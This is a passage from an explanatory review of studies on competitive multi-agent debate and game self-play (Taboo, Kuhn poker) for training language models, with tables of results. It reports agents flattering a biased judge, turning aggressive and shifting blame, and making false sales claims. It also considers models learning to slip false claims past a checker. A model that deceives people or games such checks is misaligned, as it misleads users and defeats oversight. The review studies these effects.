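| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

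The fair judge was another model that gave scores and specific advice after each round on qualities such as correctness, clarity and novelty. It reduced over-competition on all three tasks and recovered part of the lost factuality on the two open-ended ones. On the search questions, however, accuracy fell by half, even though correctness was one of the qualities being judged. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.

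A biased judge, which favoured particular agents whatever they wrote, increased flattery. When the agents themselves voted on which proposal was worst, instead of a judge deciding, they over-competed less, but over successive rounds their votes contained more aggression and more attempts to shift blame onto opponents.

The competitive prompt introduces both a rival and a threat, so either could have caused the change in tone. The main comparison also has no ordinary debate with a fair judge. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the judge counteracts competition or makes any debate more restrained. No agent learned from winning, so the results show how existing models respond to a competitive prompt. Training on the outcomes might produce different behavior.

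### Word games and poker

Some competitive training appears to improve skills outside the contest. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a method called SPAG to train models through self-play on a word game, Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it unknowingly. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it. A program decides the winner by checking for the word, so the players don't have to persuade a judge.

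Training changed the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then went through three rounds of training on the winning side of games against themselves. The loss also included ordinary instruction data to preserve general ability. The scores below are geometric means over eight benchmarks, most of which test reasoning.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
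|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction data | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Imitation and instruction data account for much of the improvement. One round of self-play beat the instruction-data control by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, and the larger lead after three rounds may be partly due to more training.

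Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the adversarial design because two cooperative guessing games led to lower scores. But much of that gap was already present after imitation, before self-play began. Self-play on Twenty Questions then raised LLaMA's score by 1.4 points, about the same as the first round of Taboo (1.5 points), while self-play on Guess My City lowered it by 0.7. A broad range of topics may matter as much as having an opponent.

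Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, report larger gains from noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. (Two of them also worked on Self-RedTeam.) One model plays both sides, and the game's rules award 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning then updates all the weights. Since moving first can be an advantage, each role in each game has its own running average of past rewards:

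b_next = α · b + (1 − α) · R, advantage = R − b_next

If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is about 0.2 and the second player's is about −0.2. Subtracting these averages makes a win count for about 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark scores fell.

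The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The imitation control learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

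Self-play gave every model a higher average score than imitation did. The gains were 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models, which had not been through instruction training, and only 2.0 and 1.4 points for the other two. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to reason at length and state a final answer, which ordinary training also teaches. Two other results fit this explanation. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games. In a test on six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the game-trained model won 59.5% on average, compared with 18.7% for its base model and 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model without game training.

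Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of opponent matters. Training against an opponent that made random moves led to collapse, and training against a fixed language model helped at first and then levelled off. They report that the win rate against fixed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won a steady 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They take the steady rate as a sign of continued learning, but a flat win rate in self-play is ambiguous, so the benchmark scores are better evidence. All of these experiments used an opponent, so they don't show whether training on single-player puzzles with equally clear rules would have worked as well.

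### Checkable and persuasive payoffs

Together, the studies suggest that competition is beneficial when rules decide the winner and harmful when an audience does. Some difference is to be expected, because a false claim about a product can win a sale, while persuasion can't change who has three in a row in tic-tac-toe.

| Study | Who or what decides the winner | What changes | What the tests measured |
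|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Simulated audience | Weights | Persuasion and harmful content |
| Ying and colleagues | Client who can't see the facts | Written instructions | Wins and false claims |
| Ma and colleagues | Evaluator described in the prompt | Prompt and feedback | Tone, accuracy and factuality |
| Cheng and colleagues | Word match | Weights | Mostly reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | Game rules | Weights | Reasoning and game play |

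The evidence for the distinction is indirect, because the studies with persuasive payoffs looked mainly for dishonesty and hostile behaviour, while the game studies looked mainly for better reasoning. A model could improve at mathematics and become more deceptive in the same training run, and neither kind of test alone would detect both changes.

Rules that determine the winner also don't require players to tell the truth. In Kuhn poker, bluffing is part of the equilibrium. If the first player checks, a second player holding the worst card should bet a third of the time. Taboo rewards the attacker for misleading the defender. Cheng and colleagues say they don't know whether their models learned to cheat or bluff, and urge developers to test for this.

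The debates come closest to comparing tasks with and without checkable answers within one study. Competition multiplied the over-competition score by 2.7 on search questions, which have known answers, and by more than 4 on the two open-ended tasks. This is consistent with the idea that agents use less rhetoric when their answers can be checked. But essays tend to involve more rhetoric anyway, and even on the search questions the prompt said that an evaluator would choose the winner.

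A direct test would keep the model and the sales task fixed and change only the payoff, for instance by making any pitch with a detected false claim lose. In the earlier example, where false pitches beat honest ones 60% of the time, a check that caught half of the false pitches would cut their share from 5% to about 3% in one round. Catching just over one in six would stop their share from growing. The model might then learn to make false claims that the check misses, so the final pitches would need to be evaluated with a different checker. The model would also need to be tested on the reasoning benchmarks used for the games.
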